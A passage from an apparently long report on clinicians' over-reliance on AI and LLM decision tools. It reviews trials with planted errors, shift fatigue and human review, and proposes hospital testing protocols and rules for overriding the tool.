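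The researchers think physicians had trouble distinguishing passages that establish the answer from passages that are only on the right topic. Suppose a tool recommends clarithromycin for the 74-year-old patient on warfarin and cites a guideline that lists it as a treatment for pneumonia. The guideline is genuine and relevant, but the passage doesn't address whether clarithromycin is safe with warfarin. A hurried clinician could check the link, find the drug's name and feel reassured.

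The physicians in this study had to judge every passage before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. Clinicians in practice can skip the sources. A hospital that relies on citations to prevent errors should therefore test whether its staff can recognise a citation that doesn't support the advice.

### Planted errors after 20 hours of training

Researchers who wait for a tool to make its own mistakes may collect only a few dozen useful cases, as happened with CORA. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues in Pakistan planted errors instead. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate an LLM's output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult the usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

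The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered and another 22 to receive them with errors inserted in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

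In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians given unaltered advice had the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given advice with planted errors.

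The errors probably lowered scores on the altered cases by more than these averages show, because the averages cover all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points corresponds to about 23 points on the altered ones. Consulting ChatGPT was also voluntary. About 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average includes some physicians whom the errors could not have misled.

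The trial shows that trained physicians can still follow planted errors, but not whether the training helped, since everyone had received it. Every physician also had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, and relative self-reliance cannot be calculated without unaided answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI still comes from single studies or limited designs, so the size and duration of the harm remain uncertain. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy, which they report in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

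### How much experience protects

The Pakistani trial averaged its results over all participants, but a wrong suggestion may affect a first-year resident more than a specialist. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years with ten in their last two, all of whom had completed a breast imaging rotation. The residents read descriptions of 15 fictitious breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a badly wrong one. The researchers randomly assigned each resident to one of two sets of cases, so nobody saw both versions of the same case.

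When the AI's estimate was wrong, the junior residents' accuracy in choosing what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The senior residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. For cancers the AI rated as low risk, the junior residents chose correctly in 48% of readings, compared with 92% when the estimate was correct.

The senior residents also recognised the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 for sound estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the junior residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. But the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who knew the subject may have spotted them easily. A subtler error might have misled the senior residents too. The senior residents had both more years of training and a breast imaging rotation, and it's unclear from the study which protected them.

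Earlier research, including Parasuraman and Manzey's review, gives less reason to rely on experience. Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on AI suggestions in mammography in 2023, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment of this kind as part of its evidence that readers' accuracy falls sharply when suggestions are wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues themselves read the literature as showing that experience reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. It would be reasonable for a hospital to protect its junior staff first, but not to exempt senior staff from testing.

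### When patients' outcomes contradict the tool

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting a tool once they see its predictions fail. In two experiments, 223 physicians recruited online each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

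In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
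| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' own choices could make the false labels look true. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, only because more patients in the first group received the drug. A physician who compared total recoveries in the two groups, rather than recoveries among treated patients, would think the AI was right. About seven of the "low sensitivity" patients would not recover but could have with the drug.

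Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, the physicians had no other information, and they may have assumed that someone had validated the AI. The evidence against the labels was also fairly weak. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance alone can shift the difference in recovery rates by up to about 28 points either way, so the results could not rule out a real difference of about 18 points, which is what the physicians reported.

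The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. A typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered equally often apart from chance. That was enough evidence to rule out a large benefit, yet the ratings averaged about 57.

Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert, so the deference may not be specific to AI. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among internet users who were not told that the labels came from an AI. Physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how strongly the labels influenced their treatment decisions, so a hospital can't identify who is at risk of deferring by asking staff whether they trust the software. It also shouldn't expect clinicians to discover a tool's errors from their own patients, because each clinician sees too few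 patients and the tool may influence which of them get treated.

### Errors that survive editing

Some tools draft text for the clinician to correct, and any error left in a draft reaches the patient. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

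Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 participants failed to address the errors adequately. If these ranges describe the individual drafts, then seven to nine physicians left each one untouched, and at least four more edited it but did not fix the error. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would miss the physicians who edited a draft without fixing its error. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

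*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. That limits how many errors can reach patients, but it doesn't show that clinicians catch the errors in the drafts they send.

### A live trial that found no change in notes

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of deference in ordinary practice in a trial in China, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with the patient's history, likely diagnoses and suggested tests. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and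 consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used PreA alone than for those who did not use the chatbot.

To see whether the specialists were adopting PreA's conclusions, the researchers trained a model to distinguish the notes of patients who had used it from those of patients who had not. Of the 876 notes, 576 came from PreA users. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct, was 0.57, about what tossing a coin would give on this mix of notes. The researchers also found no significant differences between the groups in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments, or in the text of histories and examinations. They regard this as compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

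The result is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is much weaker evidence against deference, for several reasons:

- Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, a design that the researchers chose to prevent copying. A specialist could still have accepted the chatbot's diagnosis and written it down in the usual words.
- If a specialist replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, the number of diagnoses would stay the same.
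- The same specialists saw patients with and without reports, so anything they learned from PreA could have affected both sets of notes.
- Many notes were missing. PreA's report agreed with the specialist's note in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the topic, and disagreed in 3% to 6%. In the rest, roughly a quarter to a third, the specialist had left that part of the note blank.

When specialists did write something, it therefore matched PreA's report more than nine times in ten. PreA may usually have been right, or specialists may usually have accepted its conclusions. The trial can't distinguish the two because specialists read the report before forming their own view. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions, so the reports probably had some influence.

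Most importantly, the researchers did not identify cases in which PreA was wrong and check what the specialists did. If it misled them in one case out of 50, the overall pattern of the notes would hardly change. The researchers could have tested their model's sensitivity by altering the diagnosis in a known share of notes and finding the smallest share the model could detect.

### Do vignettes exaggerate deference?

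Most of the experiments above used vignettes, which are short written cases, and included more wrong advice than a good tool should give. They could exaggerate deference because they leave out much of what clinicians use to catch mistakes. Chanda et al. told physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and physicians can't ask the patient in a vignette about a penicillin allergy. Participants also know that no patient will suffer. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of diagnostic advice that used only eight cases, acknowledges that an online test can't fully reproduce the risk involved in a real decision.

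But vignettes could also make clinicians look more vigilant than they are. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group contained planted errors, and CORA's answers were wrong in one decision out of eight. Frequent mistakes can put people on guard, whereas a clinician whose tool errs once in 200 cases may go weeks without seeing a mistake and stop looking for one. Recording an unaided answer first probably also makes clinicians more vigilant, because they then have a view to defend. In practice, many tools show their advice before the clinician has decided anything. Vignettes also leave out pressures such as a full waiting room or a charge nurse who points to the alert.

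Live studies do not settle how far clinicians defer to the tool. Officers at Penda often did not fully follow sound advice, and clinicians in the messaging pilots left most drafts unused. But clinicians who neglect good advice may still accept bad advice, and the physicians who used CORA did both.

Rare errors are probably harder to resist than frequent ones, but their rarity also limits the total harm. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 cases if clinicians are right 70% of the time on their own and both reliance measures are 65%, close to the figures for CORA.

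| | Tool wrong in 2% of cases | Tool wrong in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 191 | 98 |
| Right answers abandoned | 5 | 123 |
| Change in right answers | 186 more | 25 fewer |

The clinicians behave identically in both columns, but the tool looks excellent in one and harmful in the other. A hospital should therefore not use overall accuracy from a test with many planted errors to predict what will happen on its wards. If relative self-reliance fell to 35% because errors were rare, clinicians would abandon nine right answers in the first column instead of five. Whether that matters depends on how serious those nine cases are.

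Researchers could measure directly how the rarity of errors affects clinicians' ability to resist them. Two groups of clinicians would each work through 16 cases, with sound advice throughout for the first group and several errors for the second. Both groups would then work through the same eight cases, two of them with wrong advice. If rare errors are harder to resist, the first group should resist those two less often. The study would need about 130 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 65% to 45%, and more after allowing for each clinician's habits. That is too many for most hospitals but feasible for a hospital network.

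### A test that a hospital can run

A hospital can run a smaller test to find out which errors its staff miss. It should begin with real, de-identified cases from its own records. Two senior clinicians agree on the right answer to each case before they see any advice. The best source of wrong advice is the tool itself, because its mistakes are realistic. A hospital that checks the tool's chart summaries against the record will already have a collection of them. If it needs more, it can plant subtle errors that a competent clinician could find with the information provided, and some of these should be omissions.

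About a quarter of the advice in the test should be wrong. With 20 clinicians and 24 cases each, this gives 480 decisions, of which 120 involve wrong advice. If clinicians are right unaided 70% of the time, relative self-reliance will be estimated from about 84 of those 120 decisions, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. If only one piece of advice in 20 were wrong, it would be estimated from about 17 decisions, with a margin of about 23 points. Making half the advice wrong would give a more precise estimate than a quarter, but clinicians would soon learn to distrust all the advice. The true margins will be somewhat wider than these, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

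For each case, the hospital should randomly assign clinicians to see either correct or incorrect advice, so that it can tell hard cases from persuasive errors. The software should lock each clinician's unaided answer before it shows the advice. For a chart summary, the clinician might first plan treatment from a short set of original notes, then read the summary and revise the plan. For the 74-year-old patient, the notes would include the letter about penicillin, but the summary would omit it. The reviewers would record whether clinicians who had first avoided amoxicillin prescribed it after reading the summary.

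Two small additions would make the results easier to interpret. In a few cases, clinicians answer twice without seeing any advice, which shows how often they change their minds without it. In a few others, they see the advice first, as they would in practice. If the tool cites sources, the hospital can also randomly assign each wrong answer an irrelevant source, a source that is on topic but doesn't support the answer, or no source. Chanda and colleagues estimated that their 16 questions would take 20 to 30 minutes, so 24 similar ones should take 30 to 45 minutes, and longer if the records are long.

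Clinicians should consent before taking part. The hospital should tell them that some of the advice will be wrong, but not how much or which. This warning may make them more careful than usual, so the test may understate their everyday deference, though the students in the prescribing experiment still made many mistakes after a similar warning. The hospital should still get consent and give the warning, because staff who discover that their employer has secretly tested them may stop trusting both the hospital and the tool. It should never plant errors in live records, where they could harm a patient, and it should ask its ethics committee whether the test needs formal approval.

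Someone outside the clinicians' line of management should hold the individual results, and managers should not use them for appraisal. Individual results are also too unreliable for that purpose. If a clinician sees six wrong answers from the tool and would have been right about four of them alone, a single slip on one of those four lowers the clinician's relative self-reliance score by 25 percentage points. Results for the whole group, separated by type of error and stage of training, are more useful.

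Researchers should debrief clinicians the same day, showing them every piece of wrong advice with the right answer and the evidence for it, so that nobody acts on a planted error in their next clinic. The clinicians can then explain why they changed or kept an answer, and may withdraw their data. Their explanations can show whether they missed the error, or noticed it but trusted the software over their own judgment.

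## Arranging the work so that clinicians still judge for themselves

Training alone does not stop clinicians from following wrong advice, as the Pakistani trial with planted errors showed. A hospital can also change how the advice reaches them. It can have clinicians record their own view before they see the advice, have the tool offer several answers, change how the tool conveys uncertainty and shows its sources, and send some cases to a second person. All of these measures take time or money, and some preserve clinicians' mistakes along with their good judgement.

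### Committing to a view before seeing the advice

People who see a suggestion before forming their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If a clinician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's, the tool cannot anchor that first diagnosis, and any disagreement between the two is easy to see.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared using AI before answering with using it afterward. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had custom instructions. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the tool and read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, they answered using ordinary sources such as PubMed, pasted the case and their answers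 into the tool, and then kept or revised the answers. Both groups could see a table showing the source of each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it. The physicians who scored the answers did not know which group each came from.

| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (cases) | 27 (108) | 43 (146) |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 10 min 31 s | 11 min 28 s |
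| AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The AI-second group had scored 75% before seeing the tool's output, so physicians scored higher with the tool in either order. The three-point gap between the orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference, though it was one of several secondary comparisons. The AI-first group was also about a minute faster per case, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. That exclusion raised the difference to 92 seconds per case, or about half an hour over 20 patients.

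The tool's accuracy may explain why these results seem to favour showing the advice first. The tool alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no errors. When a tool is better than its users, any order that makes them follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. Anchoring on the advice is harmful when the tool is wrong, and the trial did not compare the two orders separately for those cases. Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians who saw the advice first anchored on it, as radiologists did in earlier research, but they did not measure this. Committing to an answer first did not remove the risk. After physicians in the AI-second group saw the advice, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

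The researchers did find evidence that the model anchored on physicians' answers, although they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, they checked how often the model's supposedly independent list contained all three diagnoses that an AI-second physician had first given. It did so in 48% of cases when the model had seen those diagnoses and in 3% when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample came from only two of the six written cases and an LLM judged which diagnoses matched. Still, a clinician could easily mistake a list influenced by their own answer for an independent second opinion.

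Software can guarantee that the clinician and the model answer independently, which a prompt evidently can't. The software can lock the clinician's answer, send the model only the case, and compare the two answers once the model has replied.

Committing first may also make clinicians too attached to their own answers. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, pooled six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals read scans, heart tracings or endoscopy videos, recorded a diagnosis, and then saw advice from a simulated AI that was usually about 80% accurate. When the advice contradicted them, they kept their first answer 72% of the time. The published odds imply that participants who were right kept their answer roughly five times as often as they switched to wrong advice, but that those who were wrong also kept theirs roughly twice as often as they accepted a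 correction. Accuracy rose by only 3.5 percentage points in the pooled analysis, though the paper's abstract gives the gain as 2 points.

Cabitza and colleagues didn't test a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show that committing to an answer caused the stubbornness. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they adopted its correct advice in 64% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. The type of task and the evidence that the tool supplies probably also affect whether clinicians change their answers.

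Penda's tool comments only after the clinician has filled in a field and moved on, so the clinician commits to a judgment first without an extra step. But the model uses the clinician's entry and may echo it. Where a tool would otherwise show its advice first, a hospital could ask the clinician to write one line beforehand, naming the most likely diagnosis and the most dangerous one not yet excluded. That would take perhaps 20 seconds per patient, or about seven minutes for 20 patients. It makes most sense for new or worsening problems and would add little for repeat prescriptions.

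### One answer or several

When a tool gives several answers, the clinician has to compare them against the findings instead of simply accepting or rejecting one. This comparison may bring up a diagnosis that neither the clinician nor the tool would have put first. Everett and colleagues designed their tool to give five diagnoses and seven next steps, when the physicians needed only three of each, to broaden the physicians' thinking. They did not test a version that gave one answer, so it isn't clear how much the longer lists helped.

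Longer lists take more time to read and may prompt needless tests. Seven suggested next steps for a patient with a cough could easily include three that she doesn't need, and some clinicians will order them to avoid having to explain why they didn't. A list can also look complete when it isn't. For the 74-year-old patient, pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung are all sensible suggestions, but a clinician won't learn from a list of diagnoses to ask about penicillin. The tool in the trial also gave different physicians different lists for the same case, so a clinician who reads one list can't know what another run would have added.

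The tool can also criticise the clinician's plan without offering its own diagnosis, which leaves the first judgement to the clinician. Researchers built programs of this kind in the early 1980s, and Penda's alerts work similarly. If the clinician has framed the problem wrongly, though, such a tool may only improve the details of a bad plan.

Nobody seems to have compared these formats directly in clinical work. Until someone does, a short list with one finding against each diagnosis seems a reasonable choice, because the clinician can check the finding.

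### Showing how sure the tool is

Clinicians would defer more wisely if they knew when the tool was likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested a way to signal this in their second trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a score and a traffic light for each case.

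Three LLMs rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the light. The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which was also the model behind the advice. According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to show red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

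Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain if it holds up, though a gain of 1.4 points, the low end of the interval, would hardly matter in practice. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

The traffic light fails when the raters share the adviser's mistake. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 wrong recommendations and each rater misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, all three will miss about one of the 100 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If they all miss the same 20, the light could be green for 20 wrong recommendations, and the clinician would have more reason to trust them than with no light. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so the number is probably between 1 and 20. All three would also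 miss an allergy recorded only in a scanned letter that none of them received.

The trial may have been an easy test in this respect, because GPT-5.1 was judging errors the researchers had inserted, not its own mistakes. A fairer test would use errors that the advising model had made on its own, and would report how often the light was green for them.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a red light was likely to be correct. On a ward, where most advice is sound, most red lights would probably be false alarms, and clinicians might soon ignore them.

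A tool can report how well it has done on similar past cases. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on a study of 272 people. Seeing these figures improved participants' decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while seeing the system's overall accuracy did not.

The 272 people were not clinicians, however. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to have described the same study earlier, as it has overlapping authors and the same number of participants and five groups. The participants were US adults recruited online through Prolific, and they had to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The other four saw an AI's prediction, either by itself or with its overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar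 people. The researchers calculated the last figure by training a second model to find the kinds of people for whom the first tended to be wrong.

Behzad and colleagues reported that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions compared with none, but Gurney and colleagues write that overall accuracy did not help at all. The two accounts may use different comparison groups, but the claim that knowing overall accuracy doesn't help needs more support. Participants also found out after every prediction whether they had been right, which clinicians seldom do, so they could quickly learn how far to trust the figures.

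Even so, the idea suits medicine. Adam Hart's sepsis alert would have carried less weight if the screen had also shown that few past alerts for dialysis patients were right. The hospital would need enough past cases to estimate this reliably. If the tool was right for 40 of 50 similar patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Patients can also be matched only on what their records contain, so the figure would not account for a catheter that nobody had recorded.

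### Explanations and sources

Designers have often hoped that clinicians would spot bad advice if the tool's advice came with an explanation. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw only an AI's predictions, while others also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

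| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 points |
| Sound predictions with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Systematically biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Although the heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, they recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval includes a benefit of up to seven points, but even that would leave clinicians about four points worse off than without the AI.

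A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but the clinician still has to guess whether the model's conclusion is right. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue that physicians can't verify an answer using heat maps or Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. More detail may not help. Behzad and colleagues cite research in which people who had too much information about a model followed its advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

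A source is a better kind of explanation, because a clinician can read it and find that it contradicts the advice. But the clinician has to read it carefully, and the physicians who used CORA often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. A tool can make careful reading quicker by putting the relevant words and their date next to each statement. If the summary says "warfarin 5 mg" and the text beside it reads "warfarin 5 mg, clinic note, March", the clinician can see that the dose may be out of date. Even at 10 seconds each, checking five statements for each of 20 patients takes about 17 minutes.

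### How attention fades during a shift

These arrangements all depend on clinicians continuing to make the effort, and a study of SHAKED suggests that many won't. SHAKED is a tool built on several LLMs that proposes diagnoses and treatments in the emergency departments of the Rambam hospital in Haifa. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. For four weeks, researchers followed 1,138 patients in two emergency units, only one of which had the tool.

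The odds that a physician would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a physician who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Poor advice does not seem to explain the decline, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate.

Use also fell over the four weeks, from 68% to 30%. Yesil also attributes this decline to fatigue during shifts, but that can't easily explain a drop from week to week unless the shifts grew longer. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which patients the tool helped with. They were more likely to use it when consulting radiology, so they seem to have chosen which cases to use it for. Physicians near the end of a shift may also have had fewer new patients to assess.

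The tool made no measurable difference to length of stay, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the tool, but this could be due to chance. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers claimed much larger savings of an hour in the time needed to admit patients and 25 minutes in the wait for a specialist. These measures differ from the study's, but a hospital should ask for the controlled comparison before relying on the developers' figures.

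The study measured whether physicians opened a tool, so it is only indirect evidence of how carefully they check advice. But checking advice, like opening the tool, is optional and takes time, so physicians would probably skip it in the same circumstances. An emergency clinician in *Understanding acute vertigo in emergency care in a large London teaching hospital* said of any new tool that "it shouldn't add to our time." An important check should therefore take very little effort at the end of a shift, or the hospital should assign it to someone who has just started one.

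### Is human review a sufficient safeguard?

Clinician review, which hospitals and suppliers often cite in answer to concerns about AI errors, can take more time than the tool saves. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day and spends three minutes checking the tool's output for each would spend an hour a day on checks. In a clinic with fifteen-minute appointments, that is a fifth of every visit. The chart summaries at NYU saved an average of 18 seconds per visit, or six minutes for 20 patients, which is a tenth of the time the checks would take.

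Three minutes may not be enough, either. NYU gave its residents ten minutes to read a hospital record before editing a summary, and at that rate 20 patients would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Nobody can fit that into a normal clinic, so if a rule requires a full check of every summary, clinicians will mostly tick the box without doing one. The rule could also do harm if the hospital removed other safeguards because it believed clinicians were checking.

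Clinicians who review an AI's recommendations also let errors through. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes 1,469 visits in 2024 to 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, probably in the Penda network. Physicians who examined the records judged that the LLM had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits. In 67 of these (58%), the recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. The tool may not have caused all 67, since some clinicians might have done the same thing without it.

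The same clinicians also used the tool to remove risks. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a danger to the patient that the final notes fully resolved. By this count the tool may have done more good than harm, although the count doesn't measure how serious each error was. Human review was not a sufficient safeguard in these clinics, but that alone would not have justified switching the tool off.

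### Reserving checks for high-risk cases

Defenders of human review can reply that clinicians don't need to check every patient. Spending three minutes on each of the five riskiest patients out of 20 would take 15 minutes, and the checks could be more thorough. In the fact-checking research reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), the best policy went further by automating the cases in which the AI was confident and leaving the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

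This reply is right that clinicians have limited time, but it depends on knowing which cases are risky. An AI's confidence is a poor guide to risk in medicine, where a confident mistake can kill. The summary that omitted the penicillin allergy contained no sign of doubt, so clinicians who checked only uncertain output would have missed the error.

*Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested LLMs on emergency records that earlier rules had already flagged for a possible missed diagnosis. Having an LLM choose which of these records to review would have cut one physician's reviewing time from 24 hours to 12.2, while keeping more than 80% of the true cases. The reviews took place after the patients' visits, so the results may not apply to checks during a clinic.

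If a clinic could do equally well, it could check 10 of its 20 patients in half an hour, and those 10 would have about 80% of the serious errors. Suppose clinicians notice 65% of the errors among the patients they check, close to the share of CORA's wrong answers that physicians resisted. They would then catch 52% of all serious errors (0.80 × 0.65), compared with 65% if they spent an hour checking everyone. Halving the time would therefore mean missing 13 more of every 100 serious errors. The time saved may justify that, particularly if clinicians check more carefully when they have fewer patients to review. But about half of the serious errors would still reach patients unless another safeguard stopped them.

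A second person can catch some of the errors the first one misses. Two people who each notice 65% of errors will together notice about 88%, provided that they miss errors independently. If the second person reads the tool's summary and the first clinician's conclusion before opening the record, both may miss the same error. The second person should start from the record and form a view before seeing either. This takes another clinician's time and may delay treatment, so it suits decisions that are hard to reverse and can safely wait, such as starting chemotherapy. Treatment for suspected sepsis should not wait for a second review of the record, but a colleague can come to the bedside.

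Disagreement is another good reason to call a colleague. If the clinician has committed to a view and the tool contradicts it on a serious matter, one of the two must be wrong, so a third opinion is more useful than in a routine case. The hospital should apply the same rule whether the clinician intends to follow the tool or override it. If only overrides need a colleague's approval, following the tool becomes the easier choice even when it is wrong.

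Disagreement won't reveal an error that the clinician and the tool share, so some treatments should prompt a check even when the two agree. For example, a pharmacist could call the prescriber whenever a patient with an empty allergy list is about to receive a penicillin for the first time. The call might take a minute, and most calls would turn up no problem. The pharmacist would have asked whether anyone had checked with the 74-year-old patient about allergies, and the clinician would have had to go and ask her.

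## Deciding who may overrule the tool and who is responsible

Before a hospital switches the tool on, it should decide who settles disagreements, such as when a pharmacist questions a penicillin order or a nurse refuses to give the fluids that a sepsis protocol calls for. Otherwise the decision tends to fall to the most senior person in the room, who can cite the tool's output for support.

### A local rule for overrides

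The clinician responsible for a decision should be free to overrule the tool without asking permission. For example, a prescriber can overrule it when choosing a medicine, and a nurse can overrule it when judging whether it is safe to start an infusion. Hard stops are an exception, because the hospital has decided in advance that a second person must agree. Managers can choose the tool, set its thresholds and switch it off, but they shouldn't tell a clinician to follow its advice for a particular patient.

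The rule also has to cover disagreements between staff. A nurse or a first-year doctor may have the right to override the tool on paper, yet find it very hard to contradict a senior colleague who agrees with it. A workable procedure might be:

1. The person who objects names the fact that worries them, such as a dialysis catheter in a patient who is about to receive fluids.
2. The person who supports the advice answers with a reason about that patient. The existence of an alert or a protocol is not enough.
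3. If they still disagree, either of them can call a named senior doctor, who must respond within a set time, perhaps five minutes for suspected sepsis.
4. Meanwhile, staff continue with every part of the treatment that nobody disputes.

Under this procedure, the charge nurse in Adam Hart's case would have had to answer his point about the woman's kidneys, and a doctor would have been required to step in, instead of doing so only after overhearing an argument. The delay would usually do little harm. If each hour of delay in treating sepsis raises mortality by 4%, as the research cited earlier suggests, five minutes would raise it by about 0.3%. The hospital also needs to protect staff who object in good faith and turn out to be wrong, or few of them will object again.

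### Why reasons should not come only from those who disagree

Many systems ask clinicians for a reason when they override advice but not when they follow it, which makes following it easier. If a clinician sees 20 alerts in a shift, 16 of them false, and each reason takes 30 seconds to enter, overriding the false ones takes eight minutes, while accepting all 20 takes a few clicks. An override also leaves a signed explanation that a manager or lawyer can criticise later, whereas following the advice leaves no such record.

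The practice also distorts what the hospital learns. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Clinicians override 100 recommendations, and 60 of those overrides are justified.

| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | 860 | 40 |
| Clinician overrode it | 40 | 60 |

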